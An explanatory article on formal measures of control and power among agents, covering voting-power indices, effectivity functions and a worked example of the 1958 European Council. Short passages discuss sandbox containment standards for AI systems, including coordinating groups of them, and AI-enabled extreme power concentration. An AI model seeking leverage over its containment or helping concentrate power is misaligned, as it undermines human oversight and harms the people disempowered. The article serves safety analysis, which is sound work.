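# Measuring how much control a group has over outcomes when many agents interact

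## What it means for a group to control an outcome

When several people, firms, states or machines act at the same time, the result usually depends on all of them. A measure of control quantifies how far one of them, or several acting together, can determine that result. Most such measures come from political science and from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Scholars first developed them for committees and elections. Economists have since applied them to cartels, households and the allocation of goods, and AI researchers have developed their own for software agents and robots.

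Definitions usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that an actor in a social relationship will be able "to carry out his own will despite resistance", in the translation quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Power* (2005). Power in this sense comes in degrees, because it is a probability, and is tested by opposition. Groups can hold it too, since another translation, which the sociologist G. William Domhoff cites in *Basics of Studying Power*, refers to "a man or a number of men".

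Weber was describing power over someone, as was the political scientist Robert Dahl in *The Concept of Power*, the 1957 paper that set off much of the modern debate. Dahl imagined standing on a street corner and commanding all the drivers to keep to the right. They do, but they would have done so anyway, so he has no power over them. A policeman who directs the traffic left, when most of it would have gone straight on, does have power over the drivers.

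Power to do something is a wider idea than power over someone. A person alone on an island who can build a boat has the power to leave, despite having power over nobody. Philosophers disagree about how the two are related. Amy Allen and Steven Lukes treat power over others as one particular ability, the ability to impose one's will, while Hanna Pitkin and Thomas Wartenberg think the two are different concepts that should not be merged. Formal work mostly starts from the wider idea. The philosopher Pablo Gilabert, in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, gives a definition close to the mathematical one, in which an agent has power with respect to an outcome to the extent that the agent can voluntarily determine it. This includes power over a person when the outcome includes that person's situation.

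### Agents, actions and outcomes

An *agent* is anyone or anything that chooses actions, such as a person, a firm, a state or an AI system. An *outcome* is the state of affairs that results once every agent has acted. A *group*, which game theorists call a coalition, is a set of agents that can coordinate their actions. A *game form* consists of the agents, the actions open to each, and the outcome of every combination of actions. It does not include the agents' preferences. For example, a list of voters, a ballot paper and a counting rule make up a game form, and adding the voters' preferences makes it a game. *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) explains this distinction between game forms and games.

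Three more terms help describe agents that act many times. A *policy* is a rule that fixes an agent's action in each situation it might face. A *reward function* represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each situation. *Discounting* makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now has a present value of 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 0.35.

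### A vote among three

Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom must answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote, and nobody may abstain. Ruth can face four situations.

| Sam and Tom vote | Result if Ruth votes Yes | Result if Ruth votes No | Is Ruth decisive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, Yes | Yes | Yes | no |
| Yes, No | Yes | No | yes |
| No, Yes | Yes | No | yes |
| No, No | No | No | no |

A group's *guaranteed control* is what it can bring about whatever everyone else does. Suppose Ruth, Sam and Tom choose between two options by majority vote. Ruth alone can't guarantee either result, because Sam and Tom can both vote the other way and win. Ruth and Sam together can guarantee either one, since two matching votes are a majority. In the standard formal definition, which appears in *Beyond Ability* (2026), a group has guaranteed control over a set of outcomes if it has a joint plan that keeps the result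 in that set however the other agents act.

Ruth's position looks much better if Sam and Tom are not trying to beat her. An agent is *decisive* when she could change the outcome by changing her own action, given what the others do. Ruth is decisive in the two middle rows. If Sam and Tom each toss a fair coin, the four rows are equally likely, so she is decisive half the time. *Typical control* is how often, or how far, a group decides the outcome when the others follow an assumed pattern of behavior. The coin-toss pattern goes back to the British geneticist Lionel Penrose, who gave the first definition of this kind of voting power in 1946, according to *LS Penrose's limit theorem*.

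Dahl's measure of power gives the same answer. He took the probability that something happens if A acts and subtracted the probability that it happens if A does not. In one of his examples, a president's televised appeal raises the probability of a Senate tax increase from 0.1 to 0.4, so the amount of power is 0.3. The result is Yes in three of the four rows where Ruth votes Yes and in one of the four where she votes No, a difference of one half.

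The two kinds of control can also move in opposite directions. If the rule changes so that Yes needs all three votes, Ruth's guaranteed control rises, because she can now guarantee No by herself, which she could not do before. But her typical control halves, because she is decisive only when Sam and Tom both vote Yes, which happens a quarter of the time if they vote by coin toss.

### Four choices behind any measure

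Those few numbers depend on four choices that anyone measuring control has to make: who counts as a coordinated group, which outcomes matter, what to assume about everyone else, and how to turn the answer into a number.

Ruth and Sam can guarantee whichever result they like because they can agree on it beforehand. If they cannot talk, and each is willing to go along with the other, they may still split and leave the decision to Tom. Whether they amount to a group therefore depends on what they communicate to each other. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, place coordinated groups on a range from a small firm with explicit objectives to the international system, whose goals are emergent and sometimes contested. Treating "the industry" or "the public" as a single group credits it with all the control its members would have if they acted together, which may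 be far more than they ever exercise. The political theorist Keith Dowding argues that groups can fail to organise even when nobody is trying to stop them, because some kinds of group are harder to mobilise. Lukes and Haglund (2005), in *Power and Luck*, reply that powerful outsiders often make organising harder, citing the weak legal protection of American workers who try to form unions. If they are right, power partly determines which groups can coordinate, and an analyst who takes those groups as given leaves some of that power out.

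The choice of outcomes can change the answer just as much. Dahl, James March and David Nasatir ranked 34 United States senators by their apparent influence on votes between 1946 and 1954. Senator Millikin was near the top on tax and economic policy but in the lowest of three groups on foreign policy, a difference that a single overall ranking would have hidden.

Control can also depend on whose outcome is in question. Say Ruth, Sam and Tom pick rooms in that order from a large, a medium and a small one, and Sam prefers bigger rooms. Ruth can have any of the three. If she takes the large room, Sam gets the medium one, and otherwise he gets the large one, so she can move him between two rooms. She can also move Tom between the medium and the small. Tom has no choice because he takes whatever is left. Basteck and Lojkine (2025), in *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms*, call the set of results an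 agent can bring about, given the others' preferences, her *menu*. Her menu of results for herself is her freedom, and her menu of results for somebody else is her power over that person. They show that when people pick in a fixed order, nobody's menu for another person contains more than two objects, however many objects there are. The same game form therefore describes both power to do something and power over someone. In a vote the two are the same, because everyone gets the same result.

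Measured control depends most on what is assumed about the other agents. Guaranteed control assumes they might do anything, including whatever is worst for the group. Typical control assumes a pattern of behaviour, and the figure is only as accurate as that pattern. If Sam and Tom each vote Yes nine times in ten, independently, Ruth is decisive 18 per cent of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If they always vote alike, she is never decisive, even though each one's votes, viewed separately, might still look like fair coin tosses. If they vote independently with the same probability of Yes, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, she is decisive one third of the time. That is her score on the Shapley-Shubik index, one of the two best-known power indices. Her score on the other, the Banzhaf index, is one half, which assumes independent fair coin tosses. Her guaranteed control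 is zero in every case.

One could instead use what Sam and Tom really want, but scholars disagree about whether the result would still measure power. Dan Felsenthal and Moshé Machover held that real influence depends on a mixture of diplomacy, pressure and interests that is too complex to measure, and that trying to include it all shifts the question from who *can* get what to who *does* get what. Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argued that power is an ability and therefore a property of the game form alone. Basteck and Lojkine answer both objections by holding the other agents' preferences at their real values and varying only the agent's own. Their measure still covers what the agent could get if it wanted something else, but it also counts real obstacles. This approach seems right for a question about a particular committee today. But someone drafting a constitution cannot know who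 will sit on the committee in thirty years, so a coin toss is a reasonable substitute for the members' unknown preferences.

Measures of control also use different scales. Basteck and Lojkine count the results in a menu. Dahl subtracts one probability from another. *Mapping Power Relations* (2025) expresses one player's influence on another's welfare as a fraction of the most that the whole group could exert, where 1 means complete control. These scales do not convert into each other, and Dahl doubted that any general scale was possible. He could get ten students to come to class for an examination on a Friday afternoon when they would rather have left town. The New Haven police could stop about half the students who parked near his office from overstaying the legal limit. Dahl thought nobody could say which of them had more power without being prepared to treat the two relationships as comparable,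 and that this depended on the purpose of the research.

### Power and luck

Getting what one wants is weak evidence of control. In *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, Görlach and Motz (2024) imagine three allied countries that must agree on a response to foreign aggression. A wants to retaliate forcefully, B wants a restrained response, and C wants something in between. The alliance settles on C's preferred response. C may have dominated the discussion, or A and B may have compromised without C influencing them.

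They tell these apart by changing C's preferences, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the agreement changes. In an invented example, policies range from 0 (most dovish) to 10 (most hawkish). B starts at 0, C at 5 and A at 10, and then C turns hawkish.

| How the alliance decides | Policy when C wants 5 | Policy when C wants 10 |
|---|---|---|
| It does whatever C wants | 5 | 10 |
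| It averages the three positions | 5 | about 6.7 |
| A and B split the difference | 5 | 5 |

An observer of the real alliance sees only the middle column, which is the same in every row. But C has complete influence in the top row, a third of that when the alliance averages, and none when A and B decide between themselves. Görlach and Motz propose a similar measure. It replaces a player's preferences with those of each other player in turn and scales the average effect so that a dictator scores 1 and a player whose preferences make no difference scores 0.

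It can assign no power to the player who expects to gain the most. In another of their examples, two players divide a cake. Nine times in ten, player 1 receives the whole cake. Otherwise player 2 proposes a split, which player 1 can only accept or reject, and if player 1 rejects it, neither gets anything. Player 2 proposes to keep everything, and player 1 accepts. Player 1 can expect 90 per cent of the cake but has a bargaining power of zero, because no change in player 1's wishes would alter the division. The 90 per cent measures how much player 1 benefits, and a person can benefit greatly from decisions in which they have no part. Görlach and Motz grant, however, that there are arguments for calling this share power, as economists often do.

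In 1980, the political theorist Brian Barry distinguished luck from decisiveness. Luck is the probability of getting what you want without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying increases that probability. If Mexico's interests match those of the United States more closely than Costa Rica's do, Mexico is luckier than Costa Rica but no more powerful. On Barry's account, an actor has more power if it can overcome a wider range of opposing preferences. At the limit, an actor that prevails against every possible opposition has guaranteed control.

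Luck also makes power harder to measure from records. Dahl worried about a senator who takes no position in advance, guesses how the majority will vote, and votes with it. If his guesses are always right, a ranking based on roll-call votes puts this "chameleon" at the top, although the Senate has power over him. Telling the chameleon from a leader requires evidence of what senators did before the vote, and Dahl admitted that there is rarely much of it.

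Dowding extended Barry's distinction by arguing that some people are *systematically* lucky: they get what they want without acting because of the way society is built. His main example is owners of capital, whose interests governments protect for their own electoral reasons. Lukes and Haglund object that these owners constrain politicians merely by carrying on business as usual, because a government's chances of re-election depend heavily on what owners do. They add that chance alone cannot plausibly explain why someone's interests match outcomes year after year. A test like Görlach and Motz's can answer part of this objection, because it would register influence if investors came to want a different policy and governments followed, even if nobody had lobbied. But Lukes and Haglund also want to know which political choices gave capital its position, and the test cannot show this because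 a game form takes the rules as given.

### From one group's power to concentration

Each figure so far has described one agent or one group. *Power concentration*, the degree to which control lies with few agents or with a small group, describes all the agents together, and it can be measured in more than one way.

One way to measure control is to find the smallest group that can guarantee whichever result it wants. Under majority rule, that takes two of the three voters. If Ruth's vote alone decides the result, it takes one. Under the unanimity rule, it takes all three, although any one of them can still guarantee No. A veto can therefore give one voter a lot of control that this measure doesn't reflect.

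Comparing typical control across agents has a different problem, which is that the figures need not add up to one. If Ruth, Sam and Tom vote by coin toss under majority rule, each is decisive half the time, and the total is one and a half. Dividing by the total gives each of them a third. But they also get a third each under unanimity, where they are decisive only half as often. Shares therefore show how evenly control is spread, but not how much of it there is. The amount matters too, as Domhoff's distinction suggests between *distributive* power, which is about who has power over whom, and *collective* power, the capacity of a group to reach its common goals.

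According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Iris Marion Young denied that power is something people hold in larger or smaller amounts. She thought that in countries like the United States power is widely dispersed while domination remains severe. If she is right, a low score for concentration of power would be poor evidence that people are free.

*Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* starts from Weber's definition and adds conditions to it. In the extreme case that worries Stead and Hobbs, AI enables one actor or a small group to gain power, the actor uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. Entrenchment is hard to measure from a single vote because it concerns whether people who lose control now can win it back later. But one mechanism they describe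 directly affects the size of the smallest group able to guarantee an outcome. Heads of state have always needed the cooperation of generals, intelligence services and senior officials, and company leaders have needed that of boards and executives. Stead and Hobbs suggest that loyal AI systems could carry out a leader's will without these people, which would shrink the smallest such group, possibly to one person.

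## Two robots at a gate: what a group can force

Guaranteed control is easiest to study in a case small enough to write out in full. *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over two-agent general concurrent game frames* (Chen, Ju and Ågotnes, 2026) uses a warehouse gate run by two AI-driven robots, a and b, which send commands to the gate's controller at the same moment. Robot b can command "open" or "close". Robot a has higher authority, so its commands to open or close always work. It also has a third command, "delegate", which should leave the decision to b. Delegation works in one version of the gate, but in the other it is broken, and the gate closes whenever a delegates.

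| Robot a | Robot b | Gate if delegation works | Gate if delegation is broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | open | open |
| open | close | open | open |
| close | open | closed | closed |
| close | close | closed | closed |
| delegate | open | open | closed |
| delegate | close | closed | closed |

The two gates differ in only one row, but that row is what gives b any influence over the outcome. The standard description of who controls the gate is the same for both versions, although one would expect it to differ.

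### Listing what each group can force

That description is an *effectivity function*, which lists, for every group, the sets of outcomes the group can force. Hervé Moulin and Bezalel Peleg introduced it in 1982, in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, to describe which groups in a voting committee can block which outcomes. It lists sets because a group can often narrow down the result without settling it. Someone who can strike one name from a shortlist of three can ensure that the winner is one of the other two, but can't choose between them.

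"Can force" usually means *alpha power*, the technical name for guaranteed control. If s stands for a joint action of the group, t for an action of everyone else and o(s, t) for the outcome, the group has alpha power for a set X of outcomes if:

there is an s such that, for every t, o(s, t) is in X.

At the gate, robot a has alpha power for {open} and for {closed}, because its direct commands always work. It also has alpha power for {open, closed}, because the gate must end up either open or closed. Robot b has alpha power only for {open, closed}, so it cannot force either outcome. Together the robots can force exactly what a can force alone. This holds for both gates, because a never needs the "delegate" command to force anything.

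*Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) brought alpha power from voting theory into logic. Pauly's Coalition Logic, developed further in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, has a formula [C]φ that means "group C can guarantee that φ is true". Much of the later work on what groups of software agents can achieve builds on Coalition Logic.

### Who moves last

Swapping two phrases in the definition gives *beta power*:

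for every t, there is an s such that o(s, t) is in X.

A group with beta power has a good reply to anything the others do, but it may need a different reply each time. A group with alpha power has one action that works whatever the others do, so it can move first. Alpha power implies beta power, but not the other way round. Both terms go back to *Von Neumann-Morgenstern solutions to cooperative games without side payments* (Aumann and Peleg, 1960).

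The usual counterexample is matching pennies, in which two players each show one side of a coin at the same time. Player 1 has no alpha power for a match, because whichever side she shows, player 2 may show the other. She does have beta power for a match, because whichever side player 2 shows, player 1 has a side that matches it. By the same reasoning, both players have beta power for a match and for a mismatch, although only one of these can happen.

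Which of them can use it depends on who moves last. In *Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights*, Peleg (1998) gives two people a white shirt and a blue shirt each. If they dress at the same time, neither can force the colours to match. If the second person dresses after seeing the first, she can force a match by wearing the same colour, or a mismatch by wearing the other, whatever he has put on. Her beta power has become alpha power, and the first person has lost even the beta power he had. Both can still wear whichever shirt they like, but the second person has gained an extra power. Peleg treats this as a reason to reject the second procedure as a faithful version of the right to choose one's own shirt.

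A group has beta power for X exactly when the others lack alpha power for the outcomes outside X. This is weaker than having alpha power for X, because the others may be unable to be sure of preventing X even when the group can't be sure of getting it.

When both players move at once, player 1 can guarantee something in between by playing randomly. If she shows heads with probability p, player 2 can hold the chance of a match down to p or 1 − p, whichever is smaller, by always showing the side she is less likely to show. Player 1 does best with p = ½, which guarantees an even chance of a match. Player 2 can also hold her to an even chance by tossing a coin himself, so it no longer matters who chooses a plan first. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the order of planning doesn't matter in any finite two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, provided the players can randomize.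 But player 1's guarantee drops to zero if player 2 sees the result of her toss before he moves.

Robot b gains nothing by randomising. Whatever odds it picks, a can command "close", so the chance of an open gate that b can guarantee is zero. The penny player and robot b have the same empty list of alpha powers, yet one of them can be sure of an even chance and the other of no chance at all. (Guaranteed value, which the case of the AI adviser uses, applies the same worst-case reasoning to how well an agent does at a given goal.)

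### What an action leaves open

Chen and colleagues tell the two gates apart by recording the exact set of outcomes that remain possible once a group has acted, which they call an *actual power*. The action must keep the outcome inside the set, and every outcome in the set must be able to follow from the action, given some choice by the others. Alpha power requires only the first condition.

| Group | Alpha powers, both gates | Actual powers, delegation works | Actual powers, delegation is broken |
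|---|---|---|---|
| a | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed} |
| b | {open, closed} | {open, closed} | {open, closed} |
| a and b | {open}, {closed}, {open, closed} | {open}, {closed} | {open}, {closed} |

Robot a's actual powers differ between the gates, but its alpha powers do not. At the broken gate, {open, closed} is one of a's alpha powers only because anyone who can force "open" can also force "open or closed". None of a's commands there leaves both results possible, whereas "delegate" does at the working gate. We can get the alpha powers from the actual powers by adding every set that contains one of them, but we can't recover the actual powers from the alpha powers alone.

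Johan van Benthem, Nick Bezhanishvili and Sebastian Enqvist studied the same sets earlier under the name "basic powers". They asked when two games give the players the same powers, which is also the subject of *A New Game Equivalence* (2017). Actual powers are useful whenever an ability includes leaving a choice to others. For example, a parent may be able to guarantee that a child is home by ten while letting the child choose between a film and a concert. The alpha powers show that the parent can guarantee the child is home by ten, but not that the parent can leave the choice of outing to the child.

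Actual powers still don't fully describe b's influence. Robot b's list is the same for both gates, although b sometimes decides the result at the working gate and never does at the broken one. Whatever b commands, a could still produce either result, so both results go on b's list. The difference between the gates appears only as a's ability to let b decide.

van der Hoek, Walther and Wooldridge (2014), in *Reasoning about the Transfer of Control*, use a definition that does pick b out. An agent controls a statement if, with everything else held fixed, it can make the statement true and can also make it false. At the working gate, b controls whether the gate is open for as long as a delegates. This is close to being decisive, and it has the same drawback, which is that the answer depends on what the others happen to be doing. If a used its three commands equally often, b would be decisive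 a third of the time at the working gate and never at the broken one. Luck can also pass for control. An agent that can set only p controls the statement "p and q" whenever q happens to be true.

van der Hoek and colleagues also model lasting transfers, in which one agent gives another the right to set some variable and loses that right itself. They call the ability to change what others control *second-order control*. Robot a's working "delegate" command is a mild form of it, since a can take the decision back next time.

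### From full control to full inability

For a yes-or-no question, a group's guaranteed control depends on whether it can force Yes and whether it can force No. *Beyond Ability* names the four possible combinations.

| Can force Yes | Can force No | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | full control | robot a, on whether the gate opens |
| yes | no | positive determination | one of several monitors, any of which can trigger an emergency shutdown |
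| no | yes | adverse determination | one member of a board that must agree unanimously |
| no | no | full inability | robot b, or either player in matching pennies |

The board member has a veto, as Ruth did under the unanimity rule. The shutdown monitor has the opposite power, since it can force a shutdown but can't prevent one. Rewording the question swaps these two kinds of power. If the board's question becomes "does the motion fail?", the member who vetoes forces a Yes. So the effect of a veto depends on what happens by default. A veto over a new tax keeps things as they are, while a veto over renewing an expiring law can end the law.

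Suppose the board has five members, which gives 32 possible groups, counting the empty one. Under majority rule, the 16 groups with three or more members have full control, and the other 16 are fully unable. If the rule changes to unanimity, only the whole board keeps full control. The 15 groups of three or four members now have only a veto, and the 15 groups of one or two members gain a veto.

Vetoes also differ from full control in that all five members can hold a veto at once, whereas if one group has full control of a question, everyone outside it is fully unable. But a group doesn't necessarily have full control just because everyone outside it is fully unable. In matching pennies, each player is fully unable and neither has full control.

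*Beyond Ability* also recommends full inability as a standard for containing AI systems. A system in a sandbox (a closed environment meant to limit what it can affect) should be unable to force either a breach or the absence of a breach, because it could use the latter ability as leverage. Oddly, a perfect sandbox fails this standard. No breach is possible whatever anyone does, so every group, including the system inside, can trivially "force" the absence of one. The test also has to cover every group of systems that might coordinate, as well as each system alone. The two penny players are each fully unable, but together they can produce a match or a mismatch at will.

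### Laws that every list obeys

Whatever the game, its alpha powers follow a few laws, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) sets out:

- No group can force the impossible, because some outcome must occur.
- Every group can force the set of all outcomes.
- A group that can force a set can force any larger set.
- If two groups with no members in common can force X and Y respectively, together they can force an outcome that lies in both.
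- All the agents together can force any set unless the rules already exclude every outcome in it.

Two separate groups therefore cannot force incompatible outcomes. Suppose robot a could force the gate open and robot b could force it closed. By the fourth law, together they could force it to be open and closed at once. The first law rules this out because no such outcome exists. A similar argument shows that new members never reduce what a group can force, since they can always contribute the set of all outcomes, which leaves what the group could already force unchanged.

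Two groups that join may be able to force more than the fourth law guarantees. *Strategic Games and Truly Playable Effectivity Functions*, by Goranko, Jamroga and Turrini, gives an example in which two people each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert. There are three outcomes: both at Bach, both at Stravinsky, or apart. Either person can force the outcome into {both at Bach, apart} by choosing Bach. Combining those two powers by the fourth law gives the same set again. But if both choose Bach, the only possible outcome is both at Bach. An analyst therefore can't derive what a group can force from lists of what its members can force alone, and has to work it out separately.

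Pauly stated a theorem that the laws are complete, meaning that any lists that satisfy them are the alpha powers of some game. Goranko and colleagues found that this fails for some cases with infinitely many outcomes. In their counterexample, a single player can force any infinite set of whole numbers but no finite one. These lists satisfy every law, but no game could produce them, because a lone player's action determines a single number, so the player could force the set containing just that number. They repaired the theorem by adding a condition, and Pauly's version still holds when there are finitely many outcomes.

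The laws also assume that separate agents can always choose independently. Chen and colleagues repeat an example from Li and Ju in which two agents share one chair, and either can sit down, but not both at once. If "a sits" and "b sits" both count as available actions, each agent has alpha power for the outcome where it sits. These outcomes are incompatible, so the rule that separate groups can't force incompatible outcomes fails. In many real contests, too, only one side can occupy the thing contested, so a group can force its outcome only if nobody else gets there first.

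Actual powers must satisfy stricter laws. Chen and colleagues found conditions that completely describe these powers when there are two agents. With three or more, the lists for overlapping groups, such as {a, b} and {b, c}, must also be compatible, because b chooses from the same set of actions in both. Their follow-up, *Representation theorems for actual and alpha powers over general concurrent game frames* (2026), gives conditions for any finite number of agents, but only for models that do not assume agents choose independently.

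### Ignoring the odds

All of these lists come from the game form alone, so someone who knows how the gate's controller works can write them out without knowing either robot's goals or usual behaviour. This is an advantage when the agents are new, or when they may change their behaviour once someone relies on a forecast of it.

The drawback is that very different groups have the same list. In the Council that six European states set up under the Treaty of Rome in 1958, France had four votes and Luxembourg had one, and a proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Neither country could force anything alone, so their lists are identical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives every group with fewer than 12 votes the same empty list, but this seems to be a mistake if the question is whether a proposal passes. France and Germany together had eight votes, which left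 the other four countries with only nine, so France and Germany could force a No.

Alpha power also doesn't depend on how likely a damaging reply is. In an assembly of 101 members that decides by majority, a group of 50 who all vote Yes loses only if all 51 other members vote No. If those 51 voted by coin toss, this would happen about once in 2,000 trillion votes. Because it could happen, the group of 50 has no alpha power for either result, and neither does a single member voting alone. Counting how often each is decisive would distinguish the group from the single member.

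Whether this is a defect depends on who the others are. The worst case is a poor guide if they are indifferent strangers. But if the 51 are hostile and well organised, they will all vote No, and the coin-toss figure is worthless. The same goes for an attacker who searches a security system for the one input that defeats it.

Even a guarantee covers only the actions that the model includes. Robot a has full control of the gate as long as nobody cuts the power or drives a forklift through it. Peleg makes this restriction explicit in his model of constitutions, which allows people and groups to use only legal strategies and so excludes coups d'état.

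## A council with unequal votes and a workflow shared among agents

In the Council of 1958, France is decisive in some situations and Luxembourg in none. Counting these situations therefore distinguishes the two countries, while listing what each could force does not.

### Fourteen groups that could pass a proposal

France, West Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal needed at least 12 of the 17 votes to pass. Six countries voting Yes or No can divide in 2⁶ = 64 ways. The winning groups are easiest to find by first leaving out Luxembourg. Seven groups of the other five countries have at least 12 votes.

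| Countries voting Yes | Votes | Who could sink the proposal by switching to No |
|---|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy | 12 | France, Germany, Italy |
| France, Germany, Italy, Belgium | 14 | France, Germany, Italy |
| France, Germany, Italy, Netherlands | 14 | France, Germany, Italy |
| France, Germany, Italy, Belgium, Netherlands | 16 | nobody |
| France, Germany, Belgium, Netherlands | 12 | all four |
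| France, Italy, Belgium, Netherlands | 12 | all four |
| Germany, Italy, Belgium, Netherlands | 12 | all four |

Each group also wins if Luxembourg joins it, which makes 14 winning groups. There are no others, because Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if the countries already in favor had exactly 11 votes. That can't happen, since the other five countries each have an even number of votes.

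Each country's decisive count comes from the last column. France appears in five rows, and each row counts twice, once with Luxembourg voting No and once with it voting Yes, so France is decisive in 10 winning groups. Germany and Italy also have counts of 10 each. Belgium and the Netherlands appear in three rows each, which gives them 6 each, and Luxembourg's count is 0.

Leech (2003) points out in *The Utility of the Voting Power Approach* that this result needs no assumption about how anybody votes. He found a similar case in the International Monetary Fund, where eight countries shared a seat on the Executive Board. Spain, Mexico and Venezuela each had between 26,000 and 31,000 votes, and any two of them formed a majority. The five Central American members had about 9,300 votes between them, too few to give any one of the three large members a majority. In a simple majority vote, the three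 large members were therefore in the same position as Ruth, Sam and Tom, and the other five could not change the result.

Luxembourg's lack of power depends on the voting rule. For some decisions about coal and steel, the *Merger Treaty*, which gave the European Communities a single Council, kept the same weights but required the 12 votes to come from at least four members. France, Germany and Italy could no longer pass such a decision alone. If they supported it and Belgium and the Netherlands opposed it, Luxembourg's vote decided the outcome. This is one of the 32 ways the other five members can vote, so Luxembourg had a little power over these decisions.

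### Turning counts into indices

The *Penrose measure* is the share of the others' possible votes that leave an agent decisive. The five countries other than France can vote in 32 ways, and France decides the result in 10 of them, so its Penrose measure is 10/32, or 5/16. Belgium's is 3/16. In general, let v(S) be 1 if group S can pass a proposal and 0 if it cannot. With n agents, the measure for agent i is:

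ψᵢ = (number of groups S containing i where v(S) = 1 but v(S without i) = 0) / 2ⁿ⁻¹

According to *Voting Power Measurement* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2004), Penrose himself started from success, meaning how often a voter ends up on the winning side. If every member votes by coin toss, France is on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible divisions. Luxembourg is on the winning side in 32, through luck alone. In 1946 Penrose measured power by how far the chance of success exceeds one half, and in 1952 he doubled that figure. For France the doubled figure is 2 × (42/64 − 1/2) = 5/16, the same as its chance of being decisive.

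Few people noticed this work. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer interested in whether weighted voting could satisfy the principle of one person, one vote, rediscovered the count in 1965. He cared mainly about the ratio of one legislator's power to another's, and his followers took to dividing each count by the total. The six counts add up to 42, so France's share is 10/42, or 23.8 per cent. This share is the *Banzhaf index*. (Some writers use the same name for the Penrose measure. Ruth's score of one half under majority rule was a Penrose measure.)

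Shares can mislead even when they are calculated correctly. Felsenthal and Machover describe seven voters with 6, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, who need 11 to pass a proposal. If the largest voter takes over the vote of one of the smallest, its chance of being decisive rises from 33/64 to 34/64, but its share of all the voters' chances combined, the Banzhaf index, falls from 47.8 to 47.2 per cent. This happens because each remaining small voter is now decisive twice as often, so the total grows faster than the largest voter's own chance.

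Shapley and Shubik (1954), in *A Method for Evaluating the Distribution of Power in a Committee System*, had already proposed another index, based on the theory of how partners in a joint venture might divide its proceeds. A simple way to calculate it is to imagine the countries joining the Yes side one at a time, in random order. The country that brings the total to 12 or more votes is *pivotal*. Each country's *Shapley–Shubik index* is the share of all possible orders in which it is pivotal.

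Luxembourg is never pivotal, so we can drop it and consider the 120 orders of the other five countries. Belgium is pivotal only if the countries before it hold exactly 10 votes, so they must be two large countries and the Netherlands. There are three ways to choose the two large countries, and the three countries before Belgium can arrive in six orders, so Belgium is pivotal in 18 of the 120 orders, or 15 per cent. The Netherlands has the same share. The three large countries split the remaining 70 per cent, with 23.3 per cent each. *From Rome to Lisbon and Beyond* (Antonakakis, Badinger and Reuter, 2014) reports the same figures.

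### Preventing and initiating

A country may care more about stopping proposals than about passing them, but the indices described so far combine the two. The sociologist James Coleman (1968) separated them in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, which analyses a member's power to *prevent* action, a member's power to *initiate* it, and the whole body's power to act.

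The Council's power to act is the proportion of divisions in which a proposal passes, which is 14/64, or about 22 per cent. France's power to prevent action is the proportion of those 14 divisions that it could reverse by switching to No, which is 10/14. Its power to initiate action is the proportion of the 50 failures that it could reverse by switching to Yes, which is 10/50.

| Measure | France, Germany, Italy (each) | Belgium, Netherlands (each) | Luxembourg |
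|---|---|---|---|
| Share of votes | 23.5% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Penrose measure | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Banzhaf index | 23.8% | 14.3% | 0 |
| Shapley–Shubik index | 23.3% | 15.0% | 0 |
| Power to prevent | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Power to initiate | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |

Coleman's figures are especially useful when a rule makes it easy to block and hard to act. In 1966 the six governments reached the Luxembourg Compromise, an informal agreement to postpone a majority decision when a member felt that very important interests were at stake. On an extreme reading, this gave every country a veto. France's power to prevent would then rise from 0.71 to 1, while its power to initiate would fall from 0.20 to 1/63. Its Penrose measure would fall from 10/32 to 1/32, and someone who saw only that number would conclude that France had lost most of its power. Antonakakis and colleagues leave the Compromise out of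 their calculations because, on the prevailing view, it was a political declaration that did not change the Council's legal powers.

A power to prevent of exactly 1 is the same as guaranteed control over No. With any lower figure, whether the group can force a No depends on how the others vote.

### Two states that vote as one

Suppose France and Germany agree to always vote together. With eight votes between them, they can block any proposal, but they can't guarantee that one passes, because the others may all vote No.

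If Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg each voted by coin toss, there would be 16 equally likely combinations of their votes. France and Germany need four votes from them to pass a proposal. If Italy votes Yes, they have enough however the other three vote, which covers eight cases. If Italy votes No, they need both Belgium and the Netherlands, and Luxembourg can vote either way, which adds two more. France and Germany together therefore decide the result in 10 of the 16 cases. In the other six, the proposal fails however France and Germany vote.

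The figure of 10/16 is also the sum of the two countries' separate Penrose measures, 5/16 each. A bloc's measure always equals the sum of its members' measures when it has two members, but not always when it has more. The separate measures of France, Germany and Belgium add up to 0.81, but if the three vote as a bloc, they are decisive in only six of the eight ways the others can vote, or 0.75 (Felsenthal and Machover 2003, *A Priori Voting Power*).

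An alliance also changes the voting power of countries outside it. When France and Germany vote together, Italy's Penrose measure rises from 5/16 to 6/16 and Belgium's falls from 3/16 to 2/16. A pact between Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg has an even larger effect. The Council then has four players, the bloc with five votes and three countries with four each, and any three of them can pass a proposal. Each player is therefore decisive 3/8 of the time, despite the bloc's extra vote.

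### What coin tosses leave out

These pacts are plausible. Leech lists the axis between Paris and Bonn and the common interests of the Benelux countries among the facts needed to assess actual power in the Council. The table above therefore gives at best part of the answer to who really decided European policy in 1965.

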